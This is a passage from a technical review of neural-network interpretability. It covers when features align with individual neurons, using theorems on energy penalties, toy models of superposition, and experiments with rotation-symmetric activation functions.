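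The full proofs cover only ReLU and softplus. Yamins and Nayebi expect the two-layer theorem to carry over to GELU, but zippering would need a new argument, partly because GELU falls and then rises, so two different inputs can give the same output.

The theory makes no prediction about the residual stream's coordinate axes, because a proof extends the earlier rotation argument to any invertible matrix. The transformed network matches the original exactly up to an affine map, but for almost any matrix, no coordinate in one network corresponds to a coordinate in the other. The optimiser could still single out axes, so the extreme coordinates that Elhage and colleagues found in 2023 are compatible with the theory but don't support it.

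LayerNorm adds a further difficulty because it removes any amount added equally to all coordinates, so a nonlinear term added this way doesn't change its output. Yamins and Nayebi construct two blocks with identical outputs whose inputs aren't related by any affine map. They show that this, too, requires special weights unless the architecture forces it.

### Why a cost on activity favours one factor per neuron

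*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) offers a theory from neuroscience about what neurons represent, which matching neurons across networks doesn't reveal. The theory starts from two facts about biological neurons, that they can't fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy. It measures a layer's energy use as the sum of its squared activations, averaged over inputs. In artificial networks, ReLU keeps activations non-negative, and a penalty on activations or weights can stand in for energy use.

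The layer described earlier represented redness along (0.8, 0.6) and roundness along (−0.6, 0.8). If the two properties vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, the first neuron's activation falls to −1.4 for the least red and most round object. Keeping the activation non-negative requires adding a constant of 1.4, compared with only 1 for a neuron that represents one property alone.

| | One property per neuron | Mixed neurons |
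|---|---|---|
| First neuron | redness + 1 | 0.8 × redness − 0.6 × roundness + 1.4 |
| Second neuron | roundness + 1 | 0.6 × redness + 0.8 × roundness + 1.4 |
| Variance of each neuron | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Squared average of each neuron | 1 | 1.96 |
| Energy of the layer | 2.67 | 4.59 |

A neuron's average squared activation is its variance plus the square of its average. Rotation leaves the total variance unchanged, so the two layers carry the same signal. The mixed layer's average squared activation is 72 per cent higher because its neurons need larger constants.

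The first theorem extends this to any number of factors, the independent properties that generate the data. It assumes that the factors have mean zero, the same variance σ² and the same range, from −a to a. The activations must be a linear function of the factors plus a constant, with a fixed total variance C. If M holds the weights from factors to neurons, the lowest possible energy for a given M is

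(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|,

where the sum runs over every neuron j and every ordered pair of different factors k and l. The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if each neuron responds to at most one factor.

Fixing the variance prevents the layer from saving energy by shutting down, but it doesn't make the layer represent every factor. A layer that used all its variance to represent redness would use just as little energy. The second theorem therefore requires a linear readout to reconstruct the data exactly, with the total size of the readout weights held fixed. It also assumes that the data are a linear mixture of the factors, with factor directions that are perpendicular and equally long. Under these conditions, the linear code that uses the least energy represents every factor and still gives each neuron at most one.

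The second theorem fails without the word "linear". Its original proof contained an error, which Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted, and a corrected version of the paper includes a counterexample. In the counterexample, four neurons represent the positive and negative parts of two rotated factors, u = (redness + roundness)/√2 and v = (redness − roundness)/√2, with one neuron for each part. Each neuron is silent for half the inputs and needs no constant. All four neurons mix redness and roundness, yet the energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with the same readout cost.

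We could build the same code from redness and roundness themselves, with one neuron for the positive part of each and one for the negative part. Its energy would also be 2/3. When neurons can split a factor this way, minimizing energy doesn't favor aligned neurons over mixed ones. ReLU neurons can do this, so the theorem doesn't establish the result for ReLU networks.

Whittington and colleagues first trained shallow linear networks on mixtures of six independent factors. With non-negativity and penalties on both activity and weights, neurons specialised in single factors, but removing any one of these constraints made them mix factors again. Encouraging sparse activations didn't make neurons specialise. For nonlinear networks, the researchers rely on experiments. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the factors when the data were linear mixtures of them. When the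 researchers cubed the inputs, only the later layers did. The effect can therefore appear outside the theorem's assumptions, but these networks had an explicit penalty on activity, which is uncommon in machine learning.

### The range of the factors matters more than their independence

In the redness and roundness example, independence raised the penalty for mixing because it guaranteed that some object was both the least red and the most round. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty depends on such extreme combinations rather than on independence itself.

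They compare one neuron that represents two factors with a pair of neurons that represent one each. Let b be the constant that the mixed neuron needs to stay non-negative, and let b′ and b″ be the constants for the separate neurons. If the factors are uncorrelated and have mean zero, mixing is cheaper when

b² < b′² + b″².

Suppose redness and roundness each run from −1 to 1, and the mixed neuron adds them with equal weights of 1. The separate neurons need constants of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. If some object has the lowest value of both properties, the mixed neuron needs a constant of 2 and its penalty is 4, so separate neurons have the lower penalty. Suppose instead that an object can be extreme in one property only if it is average in the other, so the data fill a diamond rather than a square. The lowest possible sum is then −1, the mixed neuron needs a constant of only 1, and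 mixing has the lower penalty. The properties can still be uncorrelated, and each still runs from −1 to 1.

Conversely, two strongly correlated factors still get separate neurons if every combination of their extreme values occurs in the data, however rarely. Dorrell and colleagues give an exact test, which uses an ellipse constructed from the factors' ranges and correlations. The optimal code has one factor per neuron exactly when the ellipse fits inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the data. In the example above, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not the diamond.

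Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset for which the best code had one factor per neuron. After they removed a single point at a corner, the best code had some neurons that mixed factors. Across many datasets, their test predicted mixing, while a measure of statistical dependence did not.

They also trained a ReLU network on a nonlinear task. The network was given an image with one lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and where in the region it was. With penalties on activity and weights, different hidden neurons encoded the two answers when the training data included every combination of them. Removing the corner combinations caused heavy mixing. Correlating the answers while keeping the corners caused less mixing, even when the answers were just as statistically dependent. Without the constraints, the neurons mixed the answers even when the answers were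 independent.

This account might also explain why grid cells, which fire in a regular pattern as an animal moves through space, shift their patterns towards rewards in some experiments but not in others. Whittington and colleagues note that the shifts occurred when rodents ran the same routes between rewards, so that location and behaviour no longer varied freely. Dorrell and colleagues attribute the difference between experiments to the combinations of location and reward that the animals encountered.

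Dorrell and colleagues' exact test still assumes a linear code and requires more neurons than factors. It therefore doesn't apply to a layer that represents more features than it has neurons, where superposition makes some sharing of neurons unavoidable.

### A special axis can represent a mixture

A task can also force a neuron to mix two properties. Suppose a network must output the larger of an object's redness r and its roundness s, which equals s + ReLU(r − s). The slope of this function changes only along the line r = s, so any ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes it exactly must have a neuron that switches between off and on along that line. That neuron's weighted sum must be a multiple of r − s.

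This neuron has every property that the symmetry and matching theorems can establish. No rotation can remove it without changing the output, and every network of this kind that solves the task must contain a counterpart. Yet it responds to a mixture of redness and roundness. Calling "redder than it is round" a feature would make any neuron that a task requires count as aligned with a feature, which is the circularity in Elhage and colleagues' definition. If we fix the list of features in advance, the theorems don't determine whether the kinks that a vision or language task requires will align with them.

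## What toy models show about when features share neurons

The proofs that favour one factor per neuron assume that the layer has at least as many neurons as factors. Toy models, which are small networks trained on synthetic data, show what training can do when there are fewer neurons than that. The experimenter chooses the features and can check exactly how the network represents each one.

### How extra directions fit

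However we arrange three unit vectors in a plane, at least one pair has a dot product of 0.5 or more in size. Overlap can be much smaller in spaces with many dimensions. In n dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.03 for n = 1,000. The chance that its size exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2).

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, that chance is about 4 in a billion. A set of 22,000 random directions has about 242 million pairs, so on average fewer than one pair exceeds 0.2. Some set of this size must therefore have no such pair, which means every pair in it is within 12 degrees of perpendicular. Doubling the number of dimensions to 2,000 squares the number of directions, to more than 480 million.

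Small overlaps still add up when many features are active. Suppose a layer with 1,000 neurons stores 22,000 features this way, and we read one of them with a dot product. Every other feature that is active at strength 1 adds an error of about 0.03, which may be positive or negative. Ten of them together produce a typical error of 0.1. If all 22,000 were active, the typical error would be 4.7, far larger than the value we wanted to read.

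A better arrangement of the directions wouldn't reduce the error much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows that the total squared overlap between d unit vectors in m dimensions is at least d(d − m)/m. In this example, that minimum averages 21 per feature, which corresponds to an error of about 4.6, the square root of 21.

Sparse features keep the error small because few are active at once. How many active features a layer can handle also depends on how the network reads them. According to the same survey, a single linear map that works for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k², while a method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs a width roughly proportional to k.

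### A network that stores sparse features

Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to test whether training would make use of this extra room. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, h = Wx, and then tries to reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

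Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The reconstruction of that feature is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features and is the interference. The loss is the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a number that sets how much its errors count.

Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. When Elhage and colleagues compressed five features into two dimensions, the network trained on dense features behaved like the linear one, storing the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropping the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon.

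Later work reproduces this behaviour. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) retrained the model and found little overlap between features at low compression and substantial overlap at high compression. The ReLU suppressed small amounts of interference. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature equal importance and distinguishes partial representation, where features overlap but some are missing, from full representation, where the network stores them all.

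### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is independently present at strength 1 with probability p, and otherwise absent. The network could store one feature and always output the average, p, for the other. It could store both in the same direction and output half their sum for each. Or it could store them in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). These outputs are correct unless both features are present, in which case h and both outputs are zero.

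| Arrangement | Expected squared error | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature stored | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Same direction | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Opposite directions | 2p² | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

Storing the two features in opposite directions gives the lowest error when p is below one third. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature appears, but storing both in opposite directions causes an error only when they appear together, which is much rarer when both are sparse.

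Recovering the features accurately relies on the ReLU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calculates that the best linear readout of h recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout recovers 89 per cent at p = 0.1 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01. A researcher who tested this network with a linear probe would underestimate how much the next layer could recover.

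The boundary depends on the features' relative importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I < 1, storing both in opposite directions gives a loss of (1 + I)p², while dropping the second gives a loss of I·p(1 − p). Storing both gives the lower loss when p < I/(1 + 2I). If the second feature is one tenth as important as the first, p must be below about 8 per cent.

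Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. They found sharp boundaries between ignoring the extra feature, storing it in superposition and giving it the whole dimension, as they had predicted by calculating the losses.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To see larger arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature received:

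Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. If all the directions have length 1, a feature perpendicular to every other scores 1. In an opposite pair, each feature scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, where the dot products are −0.5, each scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3.

The scores clustered at a few values, each of which matched a regular shape.

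| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Different shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so features interfered only with others in the same shape. For example, the networks arranged five features in three dimensions as a triangle, with a score of 2/3, and an opposite pair, with a score of 1/2, rather than as a single solid with an average score of 3/5.

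The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel each other would spread out over a sphere. When only one feature is active, a negative dot product causes no error, because the ReLU sets the false reading to zero, but a positive one does. In a pentagon, each feature has a dot product of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours, so a feature at strength 1 gives each neighbour a false reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove these readings but would also reduce the true one to 0.69. Training produced a compromise, with a slightly negative bias and slightly longer directions.

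*Spectral Superposition* (2026) explains part of this pattern. It finds that the scores in trained toy models add up to nearly the number of dimensions, the maximum possible. It also proves that if the total reaches this maximum exactly, the features divide into separate subspaces and spread evenly within each one.

None of these shapes has a fixed relation to the coordinate axes. If O is a rotation, replacing W with OW leaves the output unchanged, because

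(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW.

The loss therefore depends on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them, but not on how the whole set is rotated. If two features point in opposite directions along the first axis, one coordinate responds to both. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, two coordinates respond to both features, and the loss is the same. Superposition in this model explains why features overlap, but not why they would line up with particular neurons.

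### Dividing up the dimensions

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* calls the score Dᵢ the feature's *capacity* and treats training as dividing a limited supply of it among the features. At the best division, moving a little capacity from one shared feature to another wouldn't reduce the loss. Several features can end up with fractions of a dimension if each extra unit of capacity helps a feature less than the one before, but if each extra unit helps more, every feature gets a whole dimension or nothing.

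The division can be calculated exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares its weighted sum of the inputs, and the output adds the results and a constant. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss at the best constant is

(k − 1) Σ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. Here k is the kurtosis of the features, which is 3 for a Gaussian and larger for distributions with heavy tails. The first term measures how badly the network represents the squares in the target. The second measures the products xᵢxⱼ that appear in its output but not in the target.

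Sparse features have high kurtosis (k), so the unwanted products add relatively little error. When k is 3 or less, the network does best by keeping only the most important features, those with the largest vᵢ. When k is above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. For features that are active with probability p and then uniformly distributed around zero, k = 1.8/p, so sharing is worthwhile only if they are active less than 60 per cent of the time. At p = 0.1, features share if their importance is between 12 and 100 per cent of a cutoff that depends on how many dimensions are available.

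The researchers trained ReLU and GELU networks on the corresponding tasks and found similar boundaries but less consistent geometry. The quadratic network puts all its sharing features into one large group, while the model of Elhage and colleagues forms many small ones. The neat polygons may therefore be peculiar to one toy model, as Elhage and colleagues suspected. Group size matters for interpretability because when groups are small, some rotation would leave each neuron responding to only a few features, but no rotation can do this for a large group.

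The quadratic network has no special axes either, even though it squares each neuron separately. Adding up the squares gives ‖Wx‖², the squared length of the hidden vector, which rotation doesn't change. An elementwise function singles out the axes only if the rest of the network doesn't cancel its effect.

### Neurons with a ReLU of their own

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer to see how superposition interacts with special axes. Features now lined up with neurons. In a network with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were dense, and neurons represented more features as sparsity increased. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, because single runs often ended in worse solutions.

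However, this network only has to copy its input, and the hidden ReLU makes that harder. When the hidden layer had biases, training made them positive, which kept the neurons above their thresholds, where a ReLU changes nothing.

The researchers therefore chose a task that needs the ReLU. The features now range from −1 to 1, and the network must output the absolute value of each, using

y′ = ReLU(W₂ReLU(W₁x) + b).

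A network can compute the absolute value of one feature exactly with two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, training produced this solution. The larger experiment had 100 features, each 80 per cent as important as the one before, and 40 neurons, which is enough to give 20 features two neurons each. Each neuron represented a single feature when the features were dense. Once they were sparse enough, some neurons represented more than one feature, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more than 20 features.

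At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while some others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several more. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from that feature, so a researcher who looked only at those would think the neuron was monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain neurons like this.

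They also traced how the network limited the interference caused by sharing neurons. In one example, a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and passes half its activation to the first output and twice its activation to the second. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 when it should receive 0. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives 0.25 when it should receive 0. Nearly all the interference is therefore in the second output. Another neuron subtracts a large amount from that output whenever x₁ is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into zero.

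### When a shortage of neurons is not enough

A layer needs more neurons to compute with features than to store them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that must be able to learn any task in a family, such as computing the ANDs of any chosen pairs of inputs. With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, a network of width m can compute at most about m²/log m outputs, although it could store exponentially many features.

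The survey also describes a dispute over whether training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 ReLU neurons to output ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 sparse features. The network had a lower loss than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the training target included a small linear mixture of the features. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

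Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the experiment on the corrected task. With squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, it handled all 100 about equally well, using five to seven neurons per feature and ten to twelve features per neuron. In every pair of features they tested, transferring one feature's activation pattern to the other's neurons made the other feature's output the strongest, so the network relied on these shared neurons.

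A higher exponent in the loss reduces the penalty for spreading errors across features. Squared error is 1 when one feature is completely wrong and 0.5 when two features are each half wrong. With the fourth power, the losses are 1 and 0.125. Sparse features and too few neurons therefore don't guarantee that features will share neurons. The absolute-value network did share neurons under squared error, so sharing depends on the task as well as the loss.

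### Collisions at the start of training

Lecomte and colleagues tested their account of accidental sharing in a network that resembles the storage model, but has at least as many neurons as features, sees one feature at a time, and pays a penalty of λ times the total size of its hidden activations. If feature i isn't interfering with any other, the size of its weight on neuron k changes at a rate proportional to

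(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ.

The first part makes every weight grow in proportion to its current size, while the penalty shrinks each by the same amount. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and those below it shrink. If λ is 0.01, this threshold is 0.1 when ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.9 and 0.5 when ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.98. It keeps rising as the feature's vector approaches its full length, until only one weight remains, usually the one that was largest at the start.

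When two features share a neuron and their weights have the same sign, each produces a false reading of the other, and training pushes one of them off the neuron. If the signs differ, the dot product is negative, so the output ReLU removes the false reading and both features stay. With n features and m neurons, about half of the n²/(2m) expected collisions should therefore last, leaving roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 neurons in a layer of 256, and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths closely matched the prediction.

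The penalty gives this network its special axes. A vector of length 1 has entries whose absolute values sum to 1 if it lies along an axis, but 1.41 if it lies at 45 degrees between two axes, so rotation changes the loss. Elhage and colleagues found that the same kind of penalty removes superposition from their models but raises the loss. A penalty on activations can therefore reduce the sharing caused by a shortage of neurons while creating the competition that causes accidental sharing.

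The result also depends on showing the network one feature at a time, so that sharing a neuron doesn't raise the loss. If the features sometimes appeared together, opposite signs would cause errors on those inputs, and giving each feature its own neuron would lower the loss. How often accidental sharing survived would depend on how strongly this pushed training toward separate neurons. The hidden neurons also have no ReLU. A ReLU neuron couldn't use positive activations for one feature and negative activations for another, so the features would have to be kept apart some other way.

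Other toy models confirm that starting weights matter, though they don't always cause features to share neurons. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) made neurons more monosemantic by starting their biases at negative values. The resulting network was about as monosemantic as the best one trained with a penalty on activations, and its loss was lower. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) proves that, under a simplified version of training, each ReLU neuron in a two-layer network specialises in one of K clusters in the task, and that which one depends only on the neuron's random starting direction. With 10 clusters and 10 neurons, about 3.5 clusters on average would have no neuron while others would have several, so chance here produces duplicate neurons rather than shared ones.

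### Mixing features to make outputs larger

Mixing features may also help a network that has room to keep them apart. Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the right answer. A network that already ranks the right answers first can lower this loss further just by making its outputs larger.

Suppose two features pass through two linear layers, and no weight can exceed 1 in size. If each layer copies the features, their size doesn't change. If each layer instead has one neuron with weights (1, 1) and another with weights (1, −1), the first layer turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), and the second turns that into (2a, 2b). Both first-layer neurons are polysemantic, but the output keeps the features separate and is twice as large.

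Something similar seems to happen in a small network trained on modular addition, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. This network multiplies pairs of weighted sums instead of using a ReLU, and it represents numbers using waves of two frequencies. Its embedding has four columns, enough to give the sine and cosine at each frequency their own column, but training mixed both frequencies into every column. The frequencies separate if you multiply the embedding by a suitable matrix and cancel that matrix in the next layer, which also leaves many of the next layer's weights at zero.

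Whether this explanation is right depends on how training limits the weights. Weight decay, the usual method, penalises the sum of their squares and doesn't favour mixing. In the example, the squared weights in each mixed layer sum to 4. Two copying layers with weights of √2 would have the same sum and produce the same doubled output. Mixing has an advantage only if training restrains large individual weights more strongly than weight decay does.

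### Dropout can create special axes

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen coordinates of a layer to zero and usually scales up the rest to compensate. Because it acts on individual coordinates, it breaks the rotation symmetry of the storage model. Without dropout, features in a two-dimensional version of the model point in every direction equally often across repeated runs. With dropout, sparse features tend to avoid the axes when the dropout rate is low and to line up with them when it is above about 50 per cent. The effect is much weaker, or absent, when the features are dense.

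Dropout illustrates one of two opposing pressures on a feature's direction. At a rate of 50 per cent, it sets each coordinate to zero half the time and doubles it otherwise. A feature of strength 1 that lies along an axis then reads as either 0 or 2. If it lies at 45 degrees between two axes, it reads as 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. This halves the variance, which favours spreading the feature across axes.

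But spreading features across neurons makes them easier to confuse. Suppose the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) represent two features, and only the first is active. If dropout removes the second coordinate, the activation vector becomes (1.41, 0), which gives a reading of 1 for both features. Dropout never causes this confusion between features on separate axes. These pressures alone don't explain why the preference reverses at about 50 per cent, and no established theory does.

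Dropout also tends to reduce superposition, though not at every dropout rate and sparsity level. Some transformers apply dropout to vectors before adding them to the residual stream, so dropout, like Adam, could be a source of special axes there.

### What carries over to large networks

In all of these experiments, the researcher chooses the features, usually by making each one a coordinate of the input. Nobody has a list of a language model's features. The toy models show that training can produce superposition, but a polysemantic neuron in a large network could equally come from a collision, a rotation or a mixture.

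The toy features are also mostly independent, unlike real ones. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used data on which words appear in passages of real text and found clusters and circles instead of regular polygons. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the split between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but they were much less confident about the geometry. Choosing the best of 1,000 runs adds to the uncertainty. Developers can't train a large model 1,000 times, so the model might reach a solution that the selected toy models don't show.

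*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes research linking the theory to measurements of large models. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that when a model of width m represents far more features than it has dimensions, the features' squared overlaps average about 1/m, so the loss from interference should fall in proportion to 1/m. In open-weight language models, they found that the loss fell roughly as 1/m^0.91. The match is close, but other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. Even if interference is the cause, the result doesn't show which way features point relative to the neurons, because the prediction depends only on the angles between features.

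## Experiments that change the activation function or the wiring

Researchers can also test the rival explanations on real images and text by changing one part of a network, retraining it and seeing how its activations change. If the activation function sets the directions of features, moving its special directions should move the activations with them, and removing those directions should leave the activations with no preferred axis.

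### Moving tanh off the neuron axes

Ordinary tanh acts on each neuron separately. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, George Bird replaces it with a function that acts along any chosen set of perpendicular directions b₁, …, bₙ, each of length 1:

σ(x) = tanh(x·b₁)b₁ + … + tanh(x·bₙ)bₙ.

The function finds how far x extends along each chosen direction, applies tanh to that number, multiplies the direction by the result, and adds the resulting vectors. If the chosen directions are the neuron axes, this is ordinary tanh. Suppose they are instead the redness and roundness directions used earlier, r = (0.8, 0.6) and s = (−0.6, 0.8). The vector (1, 2) extends 2 along r and 1 along s, so the result is tanh(2)r + tanh(1)s = (0.31, 1.19). Ordinary tanh would give (0.76, 0.96). The new function singles out r and s in the same way that ordinary tanh singles out the neuron axes.

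Bird counts each direction and its opposite separately, so a layer with 24 neurons has 48 special directions. A more general version of the function allows other numbers of directions, spread as evenly as possible.

The networks are autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow layer. Some reproduce handwritten digits from MNIST and others small colour photographs from CIFAR. To minimise other influences on the axes, Bird used gradient descent with momentum rather than Adam, random starting weights that favoured no direction, and no class labels. The smaller networks have no activation function before the layer that Bird measured. Tanh would keep every coordinate between −1 and 1, giving the activations a box-like shape even without training. Without it, any clustering in these networks has to come from the way training changed the weights.

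To find clusters, Bird points a cone along one special direction and turns it through a full circle towards a second one. At each angle θ, the method records

f(θ) = (activation vectors inside the cone) / (all activation vectors).

A vector is inside the cone if, once rescaled to length 1, its dot product with the cone's direction is at least ε. In the main example ε is 0.9, so the cone reaches about 26 degrees from its centre. Bird repeats the sweep for every pair of special directions. If the vectors cluster along those directions, f rises each time the cone passes over one of them. If the vectors were spread evenly in 24 dimensions, only about one in two billion would fall inside the cone.

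Before training, the cone contained few vectors at any angle. After training, f peaked at the special directions, and in some planes the peak contained about 90 per cent of the test images. In a network with ten neurons, Bird repeated the sweep using random directions and then the neuron axes. Neither produced the regular peaks seen with the special directions, though the neuron axes gave one small peak, which Bird attributes to a chance overlap or a few stray vectors. In these networks, activations aligned with the neuron axes only when the activation function acted along them.

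A peak of 90 per cent is surprising in a layer that has to tell the images apart. One possible reason is that any two images share a large component, because a handwritten digit is mostly background and Bird's rescaling sets each background pixel to −1. If training placed this component on a special direction, f would have a high peak there even if the features that distinguish the digits pointed elsewhere.

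When Bird gave the activation function 25 evenly spaced special directions in 24 dimensions, the small networks' activations clustered between those directions, as far from each as possible, while the larger networks' activations clustered along them. With more than twice as many directions as neurons, Bird found both patterns. The activation function therefore influences where clusters form, but its special directions aren't enough to predict whether the clusters will lie along them or between them.

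Bird also looked for meaning in a few hand-picked directions. One had ships and aeroplanes on its negative side and frogs and horses on its positive side, which Bird interprets as sky and water versus woodland. Another separated aeroplanes and trucks from dogs, frogs and cats, but put cars on the animals' side. Bird suggests that this direction detects eyes and that the network mistakes headlights for them. Other directions showed no such differences. Bird based these interpretations on comparing classes of images and did not test whether covering the eyes changes the activation. The experiment is therefore good evidence about clustering but only weak evidence that the axes represent interpretable features.

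### Removing the special directions

Clusters might form along some set of axes whatever the activation function. To test this, Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with an "isotropic" version that treats every direction alike:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖.

This function shortens a vector without turning it, so it is equivariant under rotation. It equals ordinary tanh only for vectors along a neuron axis.

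| Input | Ordinary tanh | tanh along r and s | Isotropic tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0.96, 0) | (1.24, −0.11) | (0.96, 0) |
| (1, 2) | (0.76, 0.96) | (0.31, 1.19) | (0.44, 0.87) |

Bird also replaced the cone with a projection. For each pair of neuron axes, the new method keeps the activation vectors that retain more than 75 per cent of their length when projected onto the plane of those axes. It plots each vector's two coordinates in that plane, then overlays the plots for all pairs. The combined plot shows the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, and narrow clusters appear as beams.

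In the main experiment, Bird trained five CIFAR autoencoders with each function, using a layer of 18 neurons. The activations gathered into narrow beams with ordinary tanh, mostly along the neuron axes or the diagonals between them, but formed smooth, rounded clouds with isotropic tanh. The number of plotted points stayed near 2,000 with isotropic tanh but rose to about 200,000 by the end of training with ordinary tanh. Bird takes this to mean that a great majority of the activations had joined the beams, but the method counts some vectors many times. A vector along one axis lies in all 17 planes that contain that axis, so 200,000 points could come from as few as a fifth of the 60,000 images.

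Deeper networks with isotropic tanh formed some clusters, but not along the neuron axes. The data and the task can therefore produce clusters by themselves, and the activation function influences whether those clusters line up with neurons.

In many of this study's runs, Bird subtracted the average image and rescaled each pixel by its typical variation. The beams became more diffuse but didn't disappear, so the component that all images share can't fully explain them.

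Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero, gave a different pattern. In the first layer measured, the beams usually followed a single diagonal, along which two neurons have equal activations. Leaky ReLU leaves a vector unchanged only if all its coordinates are positive. In a layer of 18 neurons, that is one of 262,144 possible combinations of signs. Bird suggests that training moves activations towards the direction in which all neurons are equal, so that they can cross into and out of this small region. The projection method can't confirm this because it would discard a vector pointing exactly in that direction, which has only a third of its length in any one plane. If Bird is right, an elementwise function has led the network to spread activations equally across all neurons instead of aligning each feature with one neuron.

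When Bird changed Leaky ReLU to treat positive and negative values alike, the beams mostly returned to the neuron axes, as with tanh. This suggests an activation function's symmetry predicts the pattern better than its exact shape does.

These conclusions rely on looking at plots, without a numerical test for alignment. When Bird applied the method to random vectors with no preferred direction, some plots still had faint clusters along the axes, because each axis appears in many of the overlaid planes and any chance excess there is counted repeatedly. The beams in the tanh networks are much stronger than these clusters, but the faint patterns in some other plots may not be real. The layers also had at most 32 neurons, compared with thousands in a language model.

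Bird's networks generally reproduced images better with the isotropic functions. Isotropic tanh had lower error than ordinary tanh in every comparison on rescaled CIFAR images and in all but one on rescaled MNIST images. Without rescaling, neither version was consistently better, and in one network with 32 neurons, ordinary tanh on unscaled images did best. Isotropic Leaky ReLU beat the ordinary version by a wide margin in every test. Bird suggests that clustering discards information the network needs. But swapping the functions changes more than the clustering. For example, isotropic tanh limits the whole vector to length 1, while ordinary tanh allows a length of up to 4.2 in a layer of 18 neurons. An autoencoder also has to preserve as much detail as possible, whereas a classifier can benefit from discarding some.

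Isotropic functions also allow some changes to a layer's wiring that leave the network's output unchanged. Any square weight matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a rescaling of each coordinate, and a second rotation, where either rotation may include a reflection. Rotating or reflecting the input to an isotropic function does the same to its output, so the neighbouring layers can absorb both rotations. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, uses this to rewrite a layer so that each neuron connects to only one neuron in the next layer. Doing this to every second layer removes nearly half the weights of a deep network. The procedure does not ensure that the new neurons correspond to nameable properties.

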